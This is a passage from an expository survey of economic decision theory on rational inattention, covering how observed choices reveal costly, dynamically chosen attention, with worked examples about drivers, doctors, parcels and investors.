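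If only one bet is available, learning the state earns her 0.594 on average, less than it costs. Partial information doesn't help either, so she does nothing. If both bets are available, learning the state earns her 1.1875, for a net gain of 7/16 (the paper prints 3/8, but its formulas give 7/16). The bets are worth learning about only when both are available because the kink at ½ makes even a very small amount of learning costly.

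De Oliveira and Mensch prove that an agent who satisfies the original seven axioms also satisfies these two axioms exactly when her cost is posterior separable and sufficiently smooth. With two states, "sufficiently smooth" means no kink at the prior. Entropy, variance and the other common measures all qualify. If the agent has one cost function for all priors, the two axioms imply that her cost is uniformly posterior separable, so learning in steps has the same cost as learning everything at once.

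### Choices observed state by state

Ellis takes as data the acts that an agent is willing to choose from each menu in each state. In his model of optimal inattention, she chooses a *partition*, which sorts the states into groups, and then learns which group contains the true state. For a menu B she picks the partition Q that maximises

the sum over groups E in Q of [π(E) × the best expected payoff in B given E] − γ(Q),

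where π(E) is the prior probability of the group and γ(Q) is the cost of the partition. The results of her learning contain no noise, so her choice in each state is predictable.

In Ellis's example, a doctor knows that one of three companies' drugs will work best for a patient, but not which one. Some patients' insurance doesn't cover Pfizer's drug.

| Best drug | Prescribed when insurance covers all three | Prescribed when it covers only Glaxo and Merck |
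|---|---|---|
| Glaxo's | Merck's | Glaxo's |
| Merck's | Merck's | Merck's |
| Pfizer's | Pfizer's | Merck's |

When Glaxo's drug is best, the doctor prescribes it from the smaller menu but not from the larger one, where it is also available. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a standard axiom which says that removing unchosen options shouldn't change the choice. Her choices still make sense if she has time for only one test. With three drugs she tests whether Pfizer's is best, and with two she tests whether Glaxo's is.

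Ellis replaces WARP with a weaker axiom, under which removing an act does not change the agent's choices if she would not have needed it in *any* state. A second doctor would violate this axiom if she always prescribed Merck's drug from the full list but behaved like the first doctor with the shorter list. If it is worth finding out whether Glaxo's drug is best when there are two drugs, it is also worth finding out when there is a third that she never uses.

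The *independence axiom* of ordinary expected utility fails too. Under this axiom, an agent who chooses f from one menu and g from another should choose the corresponding mixture of f and g when a coin decides which menu counts. Suppose the driver is 60% sure of the north road, the clear road is worth 1, and finding out which road is clear reduces her payoff by 0.3. She finds out, because 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 is more than the 0.6 she would get by always going north. When the south road is clear, she takes it.

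Now there is also an even chance that the trip is cancelled and she gets nothing. If she has to learn about the roads before she hears whether the trip is on, learning is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while always going north is worth 0.3. She therefore plans to go north even when the south road is clear. The chance of cancellation has reversed her choice between the roads, which violates independence.

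Ellis keeps a weaker version that lets the agent's choice depend on how likely the trip is to fall through, but not on what she receives if it does. An agent with a fixed capacity satisfies a stronger version, in which the likelihood doesn't matter either.

If the driver could wait to hear whether the trip was on, she would find out about the roads only when it was, and she would always take the clear one, as independence requires. But she might still violate WARP when the menu changes, as the doctor does. Ellis proves that an agent who satisfies his six axioms obeys independence if and only if she obeys WARP, and that she then attends to the same thing whatever menu she faces. An agent who obeyed independence but not WARP would therefore fall outside his model, and the ability to choose what to attend to after the coin toss would explain her behaviour.

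Learning in steps is much harder to detect. A doctor who tests for Pfizer's drug first, and for Glaxo's only if the first test is negative, always ends up knowing the best drug, so her choices fit Ellis's model perfectly. As with the driver's phone calls, skipping unnecessary tests only reduces the testing she needs to learn the same thing.

An observer can find such costs by offering bets. In each bet, the driver gains x for naming the clear road, loses a great deal for naming the wrong one, and gets 0 if she declines. She accepts once x exceeds her cost of finding out which road is clear. When all information is costly, Ellis's data also determine her prior and her utility function.

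A person with lower information costs may still learn less than someone with higher costs. Suppose there are three states. Learning whether the state is the first one costs A 4 and B 7, while learning exactly which state it is costs A 8 and B 9. If a decision makes the coarser information worth 8 and the full information worth 11, A stops at the coarser information, for a net gain of 4, and B learns everything, for a net gain of 2. They choose differently because the extra information is worth 3 but costs A 4 and B only 2. Gu and Chan also use Ellis's model in their work on how people respond to news.

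### Frequencies of choice in each state

Laboratory subjects make noisy choices, so experimenters record how often a person takes each action in each state. Caplin and Dean, in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give two conditions that such data must satisfy.

The first is *no improving action switches*. Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω and P(a|ω) the frequency of action a in that state. For every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b on the menu,

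the sum over states of μ(ω) P(a|ω) [u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)] ≥ 0.

The condition requires her to make good use of whatever she has learned, meaning that she couldn't do better by replacing a with b every time she takes a.

The second is *no improving attention cycles*. The observer treats each action as a message and so obtains a signal from the frequencies for each menu. Let G(A,π) be the highest expected payoff from menu A with signal π. For any list of menus A₁, …, A_J with signals π₁, …, π_J, passing each signal to the previous menu on the list, and the first signal to the last menu, must not raise the total payoff:

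G(A₁,π₁) + … + G(A_J,π_J) ≥ G(A₁,π₂) + … + G(A_J,π₁).

The costs don't appear because both sides use the same signals, so their costs cancel.

An example in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, an earlier draft (Caplin and Dean, 2013), shows how the test works. Two states are equally likely. Menu A offers one action that pays 10 in state 1 and another that pays 20 in state 2. Menu B offers the same first action, but its second action pays only 10 in state 2. All other payoffs are zero. The agent matches her action to the state two thirds of the time with menu A and three quarters of the time with menu B.

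She meets the first condition. With menu A, she is two thirds sure of state 1 when she takes the first action, so that action is worth 6.67 to her, the same as the alternative. Her other choices are strictly better than the alternatives. But her attention fails the second condition.

| Menu | Payoff with the signal she used for A | Payoff with the signal she used for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
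| B | 6.67 | 7.50 |

Her total payoff is 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, and swapping the signals between the menus would raise it to 11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92. Her choice for menu A is optimal only if the better signal costs at least 1.25 more than the other, but her choice for menu B is optimal only if it costs at most 0.83 more, so no cost function can explain both choices. If she had been more accurate with menu A, the data would pass the test, and the observer could conclude that the better signal costs between 0.83 and 1.25 more.

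Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The proof treats signals as goods and menus as buyers. The second condition requires that no reassignment of signals to menus would raise the total payoff. A theorem about such assignments then guarantees that the signals can be priced so that no menu would get a higher payoff, net of price, from a different signal. These prices are the information costs.

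*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed capacity again has a stricter test. An agent who chooses from a fixed set of free signals must not gain on any single menu by using the signal from another. The paper applies this test to the experiment in which Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer. In the 5-point problem, using the signal from the 40-point problem would have raised the average payoff by 0.21. In the 40-point problem, using the signal from the 5-point problem would have lowered it by 1.6. The two changes sum to a loss, so these problems satisfy the condition on attention cycles, but the gain of 0.21 violates the stricter test. The data from the whole experiment also reject fixed capacity. In another experiment, where subjects judged angles, there was no strong evidence that higher rewards increased accuracy.

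None of these tests shows that the agent chose her attention only once. In their 2013 draft, Caplin and Dean also consider an agent who can choose a new signal after each result and stop whenever she likes. She doesn't discount the future, the costs of her signals add up, and each cost can depend on everything she has learned. They prove that the same two conditions describe her choices exactly. As with the driver's phone calls, each plan for choosing signals is equivalent to a single signal with a single cost.

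The cancelled trip is again an exception. With λ = 1 and even odds, the driver is right 67.9% of the time when the prize is 0.75. Now suppose the prize is 1 but half of all trips are cancelled. On the trips that go ahead, she is right 62.2% of the time if she has to learn before she hears whether the trip is cancelled, and 73.1% if she can wait. An observer who wrongly assumed that she couldn't wait would find her more accurate at an expected prize of 0.5 than at a prize of 0.75. Exchanging the two signals would appear to raise her total payoff from 0.875 to 0.888, so she would fail the test even though all her choices were optimal.

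Experimenters can prevent this by controlling when people hear which decisions count. Caplin and Dean's subjects answered 200 questions, and the experimenters waited until the end of the session to draw the one that determined their pay. If the subjects had known which question it was, they would have had little reason to look carefully at the other 199. To detect the steps of learning, an observer needs choices that the agent makes along the way. Theories of an information choice process, in which what the agent learns now affects what she can learn later, start from such data.

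## What can choices reveal about attention that changes over time?

Choices from a one-shot menu can't show whether the driver got her three-message signal about the bridge and the detours in one step or by phoning about the detours only when the bridge was closed. If costs add up over steps and waiting is free, she makes the same choices either way, whatever the menu or prize, so more data of this kind don't help. An observer needs data on choices offered to the driver before she has finished learning.

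### Choosing before the learning is finished

A simple way to interrupt the driver is to change her deadline. Suppose a friend makes her two free calls, one about the bridge and one about the detours, and a wrong turn again costs her 7.5. Suppose also that she must choose a route right after the first call. If that call is about the bridge, she loses 0.75 on average by guessing between the detours. If it is about the detours, she still heads for the bridge and loses 1.5 on average. An observer can therefore infer the order of the calls from how much she would pay to wait for the second one, even though both orders leave her with the same information.

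*A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) uses such *dated menus* to describe gradual learning that the observer can't see. The agent receives information but doesn't choose it. Deadlines show how quickly she learns, but not whether she could have learned something else instead. To find that out, the observer has to change what the agent needs to know while she still has time to respond.

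### Menus that contain later menus

*Subjective information choice processes* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2023) studies an agent who ranks menus lasting several periods. In the final period, each act on the menu gives a lottery over consumption, and the lottery depends on the state. In earlier periods, an act gives consumption in that period and a menu for the next. For example, an investor's portfolio pays a dividend now and determines what she can invest later.

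As in Ellis's model, the agent learns by choosing a partition of the states. An *information choice process* describes which partitions she can choose and how each choice affects the next. It has four parts:

- a set of information states θ, such as how tired she is or which skills she has;
- a list Γ(θ) of the partitions she can learn in each information state;
- a rule τ that determines tomorrow's θ from today's θ, the partition she chose and the true state;
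- a starting point θ₀.

Information has no direct cost in this model. Learning something today can hurt her only by shortening tomorrow's list.

In each period she sees her menu, picks a partition, learns which group the state is in and chooses an act. Then she finds out the true state and receives her consumption and her next menu. With t periods left, a menu x is worth

V_t(x, θ, s) = the maximum over P in Γ(θ) of the sum over groups J in P of
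π_s(J) × the maximum over f in x of E[u(c) + δV_{t−1}(y, θ′, s′) | J].

Here s is the previous period's state, π_s(J) is the probability of group J given s, and s′ is the current state. The act f yields consumption c and the next menu y, the new information state θ′ is τ(P, θ, s′), and V₀ is zero. The agent chooses tomorrow's partition after seeing tomorrow's menu, so she can direct her attention to what matters for choosing from that menu.

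### Can she wait before choosing what to learn?

Suppose a parcel is in one of four districts each day, and all four are equally likely whatever happened the day before. District 1 is in the north-west, 2 in the north-east, 3 in the south-west and 4 in the south-east. From the partition P = {12|34}, the agent learns whether the parcel is in the north or the south. From the partition Q = {13|24}, she learns whether it is in the west or the east.

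Two agents can each learn P on both days or Q on both days. One of them can also learn nothing on the first day and choose between P and Q on the second. The observer wants to know which agent has this extra option.

Dillenberger and colleagues construct a bet that separates them. On the first day the agent gets 1 and has nothing to decide. Overnight, a fair coin determines whether the next day's question will be "north or south?" or "west or east?". She hears the question, learns what she can, and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

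The agent who can wait learns P if the question is about north and south and Q if it is about west and east, so she always wins. The other agent must commit to P or Q before the coin lands. Half the time she has prepared for the right question and wins. Otherwise she knows, say, that the parcel is in the north, which doesn't help her choose between west and east, so she wins half of those bets. Her overall chance is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. This agent would rather have 1 for certain on both days, while the agent who can wait is indifferent.

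This indifference alone doesn't prove that the agent waits for the question, because someone who learns the exact district every day would also always win. The observer can rule out that possibility by adding a bet on the exact district.

| What she can learn on the second day | Chance of winning the random question | Chance of naming the exact district |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P or Q, chosen before the coin lands | 0.75 | 0.50 |
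| P or Q, chosen after the coin lands | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The exact district | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To answer both questions with one partition, she would have to separate north from south and west from east, and then she would know the district. So an agent who always answers the randomly chosen question correctly but can't always name the district must at least sometimes choose what to learn after the coin lands.

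If the coin landed only after both questions had been answered, the agent who can wait would also have a 75% chance, and the observer couldn't tell her from the other agent. In *Subjective Dynamic Information Constraints*, an earlier version of the work, Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2016) conclude that in models with hidden choices at later dates, an observer can detect those choices only if the agent can learn over time which decisions she will face.

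Comparing lists of what each agent could learn isn't enough either. The agent who can wait has two extra lists, "nothing, then P" and "nothing, then Q", but these look worse than "P, then P" and "Q, then Q", which both agents have. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2020) point out in *Subjective Information Choice Processes* that an older way of ranking sequences of signals therefore treats the two agents as equally well informed. This ranking misses the advantage of choosing between the lists after the question is known.

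### How much of the process can an observer recover?

Dillenberger and colleagues rank information choice processes by a *dynamic Blackwell order*. One process ranks above another if, for every partition the lower one allows today, the higher one allows a partition that is at least as fine and that leads, in every state, to a process ranked at least as high as the one that follows the lower one's partition. With one period left, the order compares only the partitions that the two processes allow. With more periods, it also compares everything that each choice leads to.

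The main theorem of the 2023 paper is that the agent's ranking of menus lasting T periods determines her utility function (up to the usual choice of scale), her discount factor, her beliefs about how the state changes, and her information choice process up to this order. The observer can't detect options that are never better than something else the agent could do, or differences that matter only after period T.

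The proof starts with *consumption streams*, which leave the agent nothing to choose later. Information is worthless to her when she faces only streams, so her ranking of them reveals her utility, patience and beliefs regardless of her attention. The observer then uses betting games to recover her attention process. In each period, the agent must say which group of a given partition contains the state. If she is right, she receives the best outcome and moves on to the next question, which the game draws at random from those she could answer if her process were the one the observer supposes. If she is wrong, she gets the worst outcome from then on.

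An agent who has that process, or a better one, never loses, so she values each game exactly as much as the best consumption stream. For the agent who can wait, there are three games: questions about P on both days, questions about Q on both days, and the coin toss. Anyone who values all three as highly as the best stream has a process at least as good as that agent's. If neither of two processes ranks above the other, some game of this kind will be worth as much as the best stream under one process but not under the other.

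A single comparison can therefore show whether the agent can follow a particular plan. The observer only needs to know which outcomes she likes best and least, and the exact odds in the random draws don't matter as long as every question has some chance of coming up. But the test relies on exact indifference between the game and the sure payment. A person who can wait but answers carelessly one time in a hundred should value the game slightly less than the sure payment, so a literal reading of the test would classify her as unable to wait.

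The theorem also assumes that the observer can offer any menu. Econometricians have shown that ordinary records of repeated decisions generally can't identify models with hidden states. Harold Zurcher, for example, faced the same two options for every bus engine each month. Dillenberger and colleagues can do better because they ask how the agent would rank many different futures from the same starting point, but such data are rare outside a laboratory.

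### Fatigue and expertise

In most models of rational inattention, what the agent studied yesterday can change her beliefs but not what she is able to study today. The difficulty of acquiring information, or the limit on how much she can acquire, stays the same. An information choice process allows past study to affect what she can study later in any way, including through fatigue and growing expertise.

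In one example from the 2023 paper, an agent can process 2 bits a day when rested, but fatigue reduces her capacity the next day by however much she processes above 1 bit. Finding the exact district takes 2 bits, so the next day she can process only 1 bit, enough to tell north from south. If she learns only north or south on the first day, she can find the exact district on the second. An observer will see that she is sure of answering correctly when an exact question and a coarse one come on consecutive days, in either order, but not when two exact questions do.

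To illustrate expertise, suppose she can process only 1 *new* bit a day, and distinctions she made the day before don't count toward this limit. She can't find the exact district on the first day. But if she learns to tell north from south that day, she needs only one new bit on the second day to tell west from east as well. The parcel has moved in the meantime, so she carries over the skill of telling north from south rather than knowledge of where the parcel is. She loses that skill if she turns to a different distinction and stops using the old one.

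Dillenberger and colleagues define both patterns for processes in general. Under *pure fatigue*, having learned less in the past never reduces what an agent can learn next. Under *pure expertise*, if she can learn one partition, she can also learn any other that would add to each partition she used before only distinctions the first would also add. They prove that betting games can reveal whether either definition holds. If a person shows some fatigue and some expertise, the games measure only their combined effect on what she can learn.

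Expertise can make people reluctant to leave a familiar problem. Suppose an agent has learned to tell north from south and can no longer learn to tell west from east. A correct answer pays 1 on a north-south question and 1.5 on a west-east question. At the start she would have chosen the west-east question, but now she would have to guess and would earn 0.75 on average, so she chooses the north-south question. Dillenberger and colleagues compare this with evidence that investors who move to a new place continue to favour investments from their old home.

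The 2016 version applies fatigue to a job search. A worker draws one wage offer per period and can examine only a limited number of them. Suppose the wage is 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.95. With one examination left, she accepts any wage above 19, because if she rejects the offer she must take the next job unseen, one period later, at an average wage of 20. With two left, her threshold is 21.9, and with three it is 23.3. She therefore rejects a wage of 20 at first but accepts it on her last examination. A worker with unlimited attention would keep a constant threshold of 25.9 and accept only 30. Economists do observe falling thresholds, but a worker whose savings were running out would behave in much the same way.

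The published paper replaces this application with one about hiring. The state has a vertical part (up or down) and a horizontal part (left, middle or right), and there are three types of candidate:

| What the candidate can learn over two periods | Job in which she is always right |
|---|---|
| The exact state in one period, and nothing in the other | Manager: one decision that requires the exact state, in either period with equal probability |
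| Whether the horizontal part is left, then its exact value | Engineer: a coarse horizontal decision, then an exact one |
| One two-way distinction in each period, about either part | Administrator: a two-way decision in each period, about a part drawn at random |

If every job pays 1 for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one, each candidate picks the job that suits her, so the firm never has to measure her attention. None of the three processes ranks above another, so no single ability score would have sorted the candidates correctly. The example assumes that candidates know their own limits and care only about their pay.

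### The axioms and what became of them

The published theorem starts from an agent who maximises the formula for V and asks what an observer can learn about her. An axiom system would also say which choices show that nobody could be maximising that formula. Dillenberger and colleagues did work one out. The 2016 version has six axioms for menus with no final period:

- *Basic properties.* The agent's ranking is complete and continuous, and it satisfies preference for flexibility and aversion to contingent planning, as in the static theory.
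- *Consumption streams.* Adding the same stream to two menus in the same proportion doesn't change how she ranks them, and she doesn't care when she finds out which stream she will get.
- *Indifference to correlation.* In each state, she cares about the distribution of consumption today and the distribution of menus tomorrow, but not about how the two go together.
- *Indifference to incentivised commitment.* For every menu, there is a plan that names one act for each state, such that she would accept the worst outcome as a penalty for departing from it.
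- *Concordant independence.* The ordinary independence axiom holds among menus for which the same information is best.
- *Self-generation.* Her preferences over tomorrow's menus satisfy all six axioms again.

The independence axiom has to be restricted for the same reason as in Ellis's model. The agent who can learn either P or Q, but not both, is sure to win a bet on either one. If she has to bet on both before a coin toss determines which bet counts, she might lose, because the two bets call for different information. The restricted axiom therefore applies only to choices that call for the same information.

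To use the restricted axiom, the observer must find out which information is best for a menu without seeing what the agent learns. In the March 2020 version, the observer mixes the menu with a bet on a partition. If the agent values this mixture as much as a mixture of the same menu with the best consumption stream, she can win the bet without giving up anything on the menu. Some information that is best for the menu must then be at least as fine as that partition. Repeating this test for every partition shows whether the same information is best for two menus.

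The last axiom is harder to apply, because what the agent wants tomorrow depends on what she learned today, which the observer can't see. If she found the exact district today and is tired, a demanding question tomorrow is worth less to her. The observer can measure this by adding a small chance of a different menu tomorrow to every act on today's menu. There are finitely many partitions, so if one is strictly best today, she still chooses it when the change is small enough. Her ranking of these small changes then reveals how she values tomorrow's menus after learning that partition.

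Dillenberger and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy the six axioms exactly when the formula represents them. Two further axioms identify special cases. If a menu is best today if and only if it is best after every history, the agent faces the same limits in every period. If full independence holds, she has no control over what she learns.

The March 2020 version reorganises the axioms. It assumes that the agent's preferences have a one-period representation in which the value of tomorrow's menu may depend on today's partition. It also requires the same kind of representation to hold after each history, and adds an axiom about consumption streams. A companion paper, *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020), derives the one-period representation from five axioms that closely resemble the first five from 2016.

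The published paper leaves all of this out. It covers finitely many periods, presents the identification theorem and the choice tests for fatigue and expertise, and refers readers to a 2021 companion paper for the infinite-horizon axioms. Sadowski's list of *Working Papers* is recent enough to include a paper from May 2025, and it still lists the one-period companion, dated April 2020. Neither that list nor the list of *Published and Forthcoming Papers* includes a separate paper on the infinite-horizon axioms. The proofs are available in working papers, but the complete system does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

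### What the model leaves out

The agent can learn only partitions, so her signals contain no noise. This rules out the driver who takes the clear road 73.1% of the time. She sometimes takes each road in each state, so whichever plan the observer named, a heavy penalty for departing from it would hurt her, which violates the axiom on incentivised commitment. Dillenberger and colleagues explain that the proofs need finite lists of signals with finitely many messages, and that partitions are merely a convenient way to get them. Such a list could include noisy signals, but the axioms would have to change, and the list would still exclude the smooth choice among all possible signals that defines most rational inattention models.

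They also use limits on attention instead of costs. An agent who faces costs uses a plan only if the stakes are high enough, so whether a plan appears in her choices depends on her tastes, beliefs and patience. In the static theory, de Oliveira and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the observer raise the stakes without limit, but over many periods, unlimited stakes could make the value formula break down. With limits on attention, the observer can rank processes separately from tastes, but cannot describe someone who could learn more and decides it isn't worth the effort.

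The most important restriction for studying redirected attention is that the agent learns the true state at the end of every period. Dillenberger and colleagues show that this follows from two standard assumptions, that she understands the menu she receives and that her preferences are continuous. An act can lead to different menus in different states, so she may be able to infer today's state from tomorrow's menu. If she didn't learn the state anyway, she would place a higher value on acts that reveal it. But a tiny change can make almost any act reveal the state, and with continuous preferences a tiny change can't make an act much more valuable to her.

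So the agent never continues an investigation. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed and then phones about detours is still learning about the same morning's roads, but in the model she would choose one partition for the morning, act, and learn everything by the evening. The postponement test shows that an agent can respond to news about which question matters, though it can't show that she responds to a partial answer by asking a better question.

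The observer also sees only how the agent ranks menus at the beginning, and so cannot test the formula's implication that she will later carry out her plans. To test it, the observer would have to ask her again after the coin had landed.

### When the agent learns from what she does

An agent may also learn from actions that the observer sees. In *A Subjective Model of Experimentation* (2007), Kazuya Hyogo studies an agent who chooses an action today together with a menu for tomorrow, and who may learn something from the action before she chooses from the menu. Suppose the driver can take either road today and expects that going north will show her whether there are roadworks. Having both roads available tomorrow is then worth more to her if she goes north today than if she goes south. The observer can infer from such differences what she expects to learn from each action. In Hyogo's model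 the observer sees the choice that determines what the agent learns, whereas in the work of Dillenberger and colleagues that choice is hidden.

In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) ask whether any flow of information could make an observed sequence of actions optimal. The observer knows the payoffs but has no control over the agent's information, and doesn't know what the agent believed at the start or what signals she received.

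In their main example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. The completed project returns 4 if conditions turn out to be good, for a net gain of 2, and nothing if they are bad. An executive who invests once and then pulls out loses 1 in either case and would have done better never to start. She may have had good news before the first round and bad news after it, though critics might call her decisions incompetent.

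There is a limit to how often this excuse can work. Suppose a share p of many identical executives pull out after the first round. The others gain at most 2 each, so the average payoff is at most

−p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p.

If p is greater than two thirds, the average is negative and they would do better never to invest, whatever information they receive. If p is exactly two thirds, the pattern can occur when conditions are good a third of the time, everyone invests once, and everyone then learns the truth.

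De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a sequence of actions has no rational explanation if and only if a single rule for changing the agent's behaviour would have made her better off along that sequence in every state, without making her worse off along any other sequence. The rule can depend on what she has done so far but not on what she does later. In the executive's case, the rule "never invest" fails this test because it would also stop her from completing the project when conditions are good.

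An observer can also use choices to bound the cost of delay. Suppose a firm has to bet on one of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, and waiting multiplies the payoff by δ. A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, while a firm that tosses a coin now gets 4 on average, whichever technology is right. No information can therefore justify waiting if δ is below 0.8. If the observer sees 80% of a large group of identical firms wait, δ must be at least 2/(3 − 0.8), or about 0.91.

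These tests can reject the idea that people use their information well, but they can't show that people chose that information. Suppose the executive paid for a market study after the first round, and the study was available whether or not she had invested. Once she has the results, she makes the same investments as someone who got them for free. Any sequence of actions that fits a contingent attention plan of this kind therefore also fits a flow of information that the agent didn't choose. De Oliveira and Lamba assume that the agent's actions don't affect her information. They report that Makris and Renou have since extended the result on single sequences to cases where actions do affect information, but that the extension to whole populations remains open.

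### Wanting to know early

The parcel example suggests a simpler sign of flexible attention. The agent who can choose whether to learn P or Q would give up 0.25 to have the coin tossed before she learns instead of after she answers. An agent who can learn only P would give up nothing, because she wins 75% of the time in both cases.

Pennesi (2015), in *Costly information acquisition and the temporal resolution of uncertainty*, uses this to characterise the static theory. An agent who acquires information before she acts prefers uncertainty about her decision to resolve early, but is indifferent to the timing when she has no decision left to make. If she cannot control her information, she is always indifferent to the timing.

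However, a preference for early news can have causes other than attention. *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* interprets such preferences as if the agent took some unobserved action between one piece of news and the next. That action could be paying attention, but someone may also want to know early whether a trip is on so they can book a hotel. The parcel bets are more specific evidence of attention, because only knowing where the parcel is helps the agent win.

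People may also care about their beliefs for their own sake. Dillenberger and Raymond's *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* studies agents whose well-being depends directly on what they believe in each period. Such an agent might pay to learn an outcome early because she dislikes suspense, or pay to delay the news so she can keep hoping. An observer can check for this by offering her early news about a lottery that she can do nothing about. Someone who wants news only to direct her attention won't pay to get it or avoid it. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski make this indifference part of their axiom on consumption streams, so their theory excludes a person who hates suspense, even if she directs her attention as it describes.

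## Is there an axiom system for redirecting attention after news?

The axioms of Dillenberger and colleagues don't cover an agent who gets news that narrows down the state without revealing it and then turns her attention to what is left. For example, a driver might hear that the bridge is closed and then phone about the detours. Gu and Chan take up this case in the last part of *Complexity Aversion* and offer a procedure for redirecting attention. They also give axioms for a related problem, in which people dislike complicated acts, but the procedure itself still has no axioms.

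### Had nobody studied it before?

Gu and Chan write that "no studies discuss the situation in which the agent reallocates her attention" after new information arrives, and that their paper fills this gap. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In a 2016 version of a paper by Steiner and colleagues, the agent already chooses a new costly signal after every free observation. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) cites five papers from 2017 to 2022 on the best way to allocate limited attention over time. The claim is also wrong about axiomatic work. The 2016 paper by Dillenberger and colleagues gives axioms for an agent who picks a new partition each period, and Caplin and Dean's 2013 draft gives conditions for an agent who picks a new signal after each result.

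A much narrower claim of a gap could hold. Suppose an observer announces an event that rules out some states but leaves the agent unsure about the others, then records what she chooses after studying them. Steiner and colleagues can model this agent but have no axioms for her, and Caplin and Dean's agent learns only from her own signals. Filling the gap would take axioms on the choices people make after such announcements.

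### A cost for complicated acts

The axioms that Gu and Chan do offer describe someone who sees everything but finds it tiring to consider an act with many different outcomes. Every act sorts the states into groups that share an outcome. With three states, the act (1, 3, 4) puts each state in its own group, (2, 3, 2) puts the first and third together, and (2, 2, 2) has only one group. She ranks acts by

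V(f) = expected utility of f − C(the partition that f induces).

The cost C is zero for an act with one outcome and never falls as the partition gets finer. It is otherwise unrestricted.

An observer can separate the cost from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the three states are equally likely, utility equals payoff, and any act with two groups costs ½. The agent is then indifferent between (2, 3, 2) and a sure payment of 11/6. The observer can't tell from this alone how much she dislikes complexity and how likely she thinks the middle state is. Mixing the act with a sure payment doesn't change its partition, so the cost stays the same. If the sure payment is 7/3, the act's expected payoff, she is indifferent to the proportions of the mixture. The cost is the difference between 7/3 and 11/6.

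This agent violates the ordinary independence axiom. If she prefers (2, 2, 2) to (1, 3, 4), independence requires the same ranking after she mixes each equally with (3, 1, 0). The mixtures are (2.5, 1.5, 1) and (2, 2, 2), but she prefers the second, which is simpler and has a higher average payoff.

Gu and Chan state that six axioms are equivalent to the formula. Five are familiar conditions, some limited to comparisons that complexity doesn't affect. The new one, *aversion to complexity*, applies when an act f and a sure payment x pass the test with proportions. If a mixture of f with another act g is at least as complicated as g, then replacing f with x must not make the mixture worse.

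The six axioms as printed also allow someone who doesn't fit the formula. Suppose an optimist facing two states judges every act by whichever probability of the first state, between 40% and 60%, is most favourable to that act. She values (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0.6 each. She satisfies aversion to complexity because she never values a mixture above the average of its parts, and she satisfies the other five axioms too. But the two acts share a partition and their expected payoffs add up to 1, so under the formula their values add up to 1 − 2C, which can equal 1.2 only if the cost C is negative. Requiring independence among acts with the same partition would exclude her.

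### When news changes the cost

After an event E, the agent updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and also recalculates her costs. She no longer has to think about states outside E, so she uses the cheapest act h that sorts the states inside E in the same way as f:

C_E(f) = the minimum of C(h) over all such acts h ÷ the probability of E.

Gu and Chan call this *minimal complexity updating*. If E contains a single state, every act has only one outcome there, so the cost falls to zero.

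Their version of dynamic consistency is

f ≿_E g exactly when fEg ≿ g,

where ≿_E is her ranking after E, and fEg pays what f pays inside E and what g pays outside it. Consequentialism requires f ∼_E g whenever f and g agree inside E. *Conservative Updating* (2021) cites a 2002 result by Paolo Ghirardato that an agent who maximises expected utility after every event satisfies both conditions exactly when she updates by Bayes' rule. The agent here also updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but she subtracts costs that change with the news.

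The investor violates dynamic consistency because she rejected a plan to switch in the second state, but switched once she knew that state was true. Here f is (1, 3, 4), g is (2, 2, 2) and E is the second state, so the plan fEg is (2, 3, 2). It yields 1/3 more than g on average, and she rejects it if it costs more than that. Any positive cost leads to such a violation, because the observer can make the gain small enough that she rejects the plan beforehand.

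Gu and Chan illustrate the reversal with another comparison. Their investor prefers (2, 2, 2) to (1, 3, 4) at first and switches when she learns that the second state is true. This switch doesn't test dynamic consistency. Someone with no complexity costs who thinks the first state is 80% likely, and the other two 10% each, would do the same, because (1, 3, 4) might pay only 1 until the news rules that out. If the three states are equally likely, the investor's initial rejection of (1, 3, 4) does show that her complexity cost for it exceeds 2/3, but she may still be dynamically consistent.

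| Cost of two groups | Cost of three groups | (1, 3, 4) against a sure 2, beforehand | (2, 3, 2) against a sure 2, beforehand | Consistent with choosing f after the news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Rejects it (1.87) | Accepts it (2.13) | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Rejects it (1.87) | Rejects it (1.83) | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Accepts it (2.07) | Rejects it (1.83) | No |

All three investors choose (1, 3, 4) once they know the second state is true. The first investor satisfies dynamic consistency despite making the switch that Gu and Chan describe, while the third does not make that switch and still violates dynamic consistency.

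### The axioms that replace dynamic consistency

Gu and Chan keep consequentialism and add two axioms. Under the first, which shares the name minimal complexity updating, an agent who prefers an act to a sure payment after learning E must also prefer a version of the act that is more complicated outside E. This already follows from consequentialism, because the two versions agree inside E.

The second, *dynamic complexity aversion*, takes the place of dynamic consistency. The observer completes g outside E with one of the payoffs x that g has inside E, choosing x to keep the act as simple as possible. The axiom is

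if fEx ≿ gEx, then f ≿_E g.

Unlike dynamic consistency, this condition works in only one direction. If an investor prefers an act to a sure payment, and the two pay the same outside E, she can't reverse that preference when E occurs. For example, an investor who accepts (2, 3, 2) beforehand must prefer 3 to 2 when the second state turns out to be true. But an investor who rejects an act may change her mind, so news can lead her to take up a complicated act that she had turned down.

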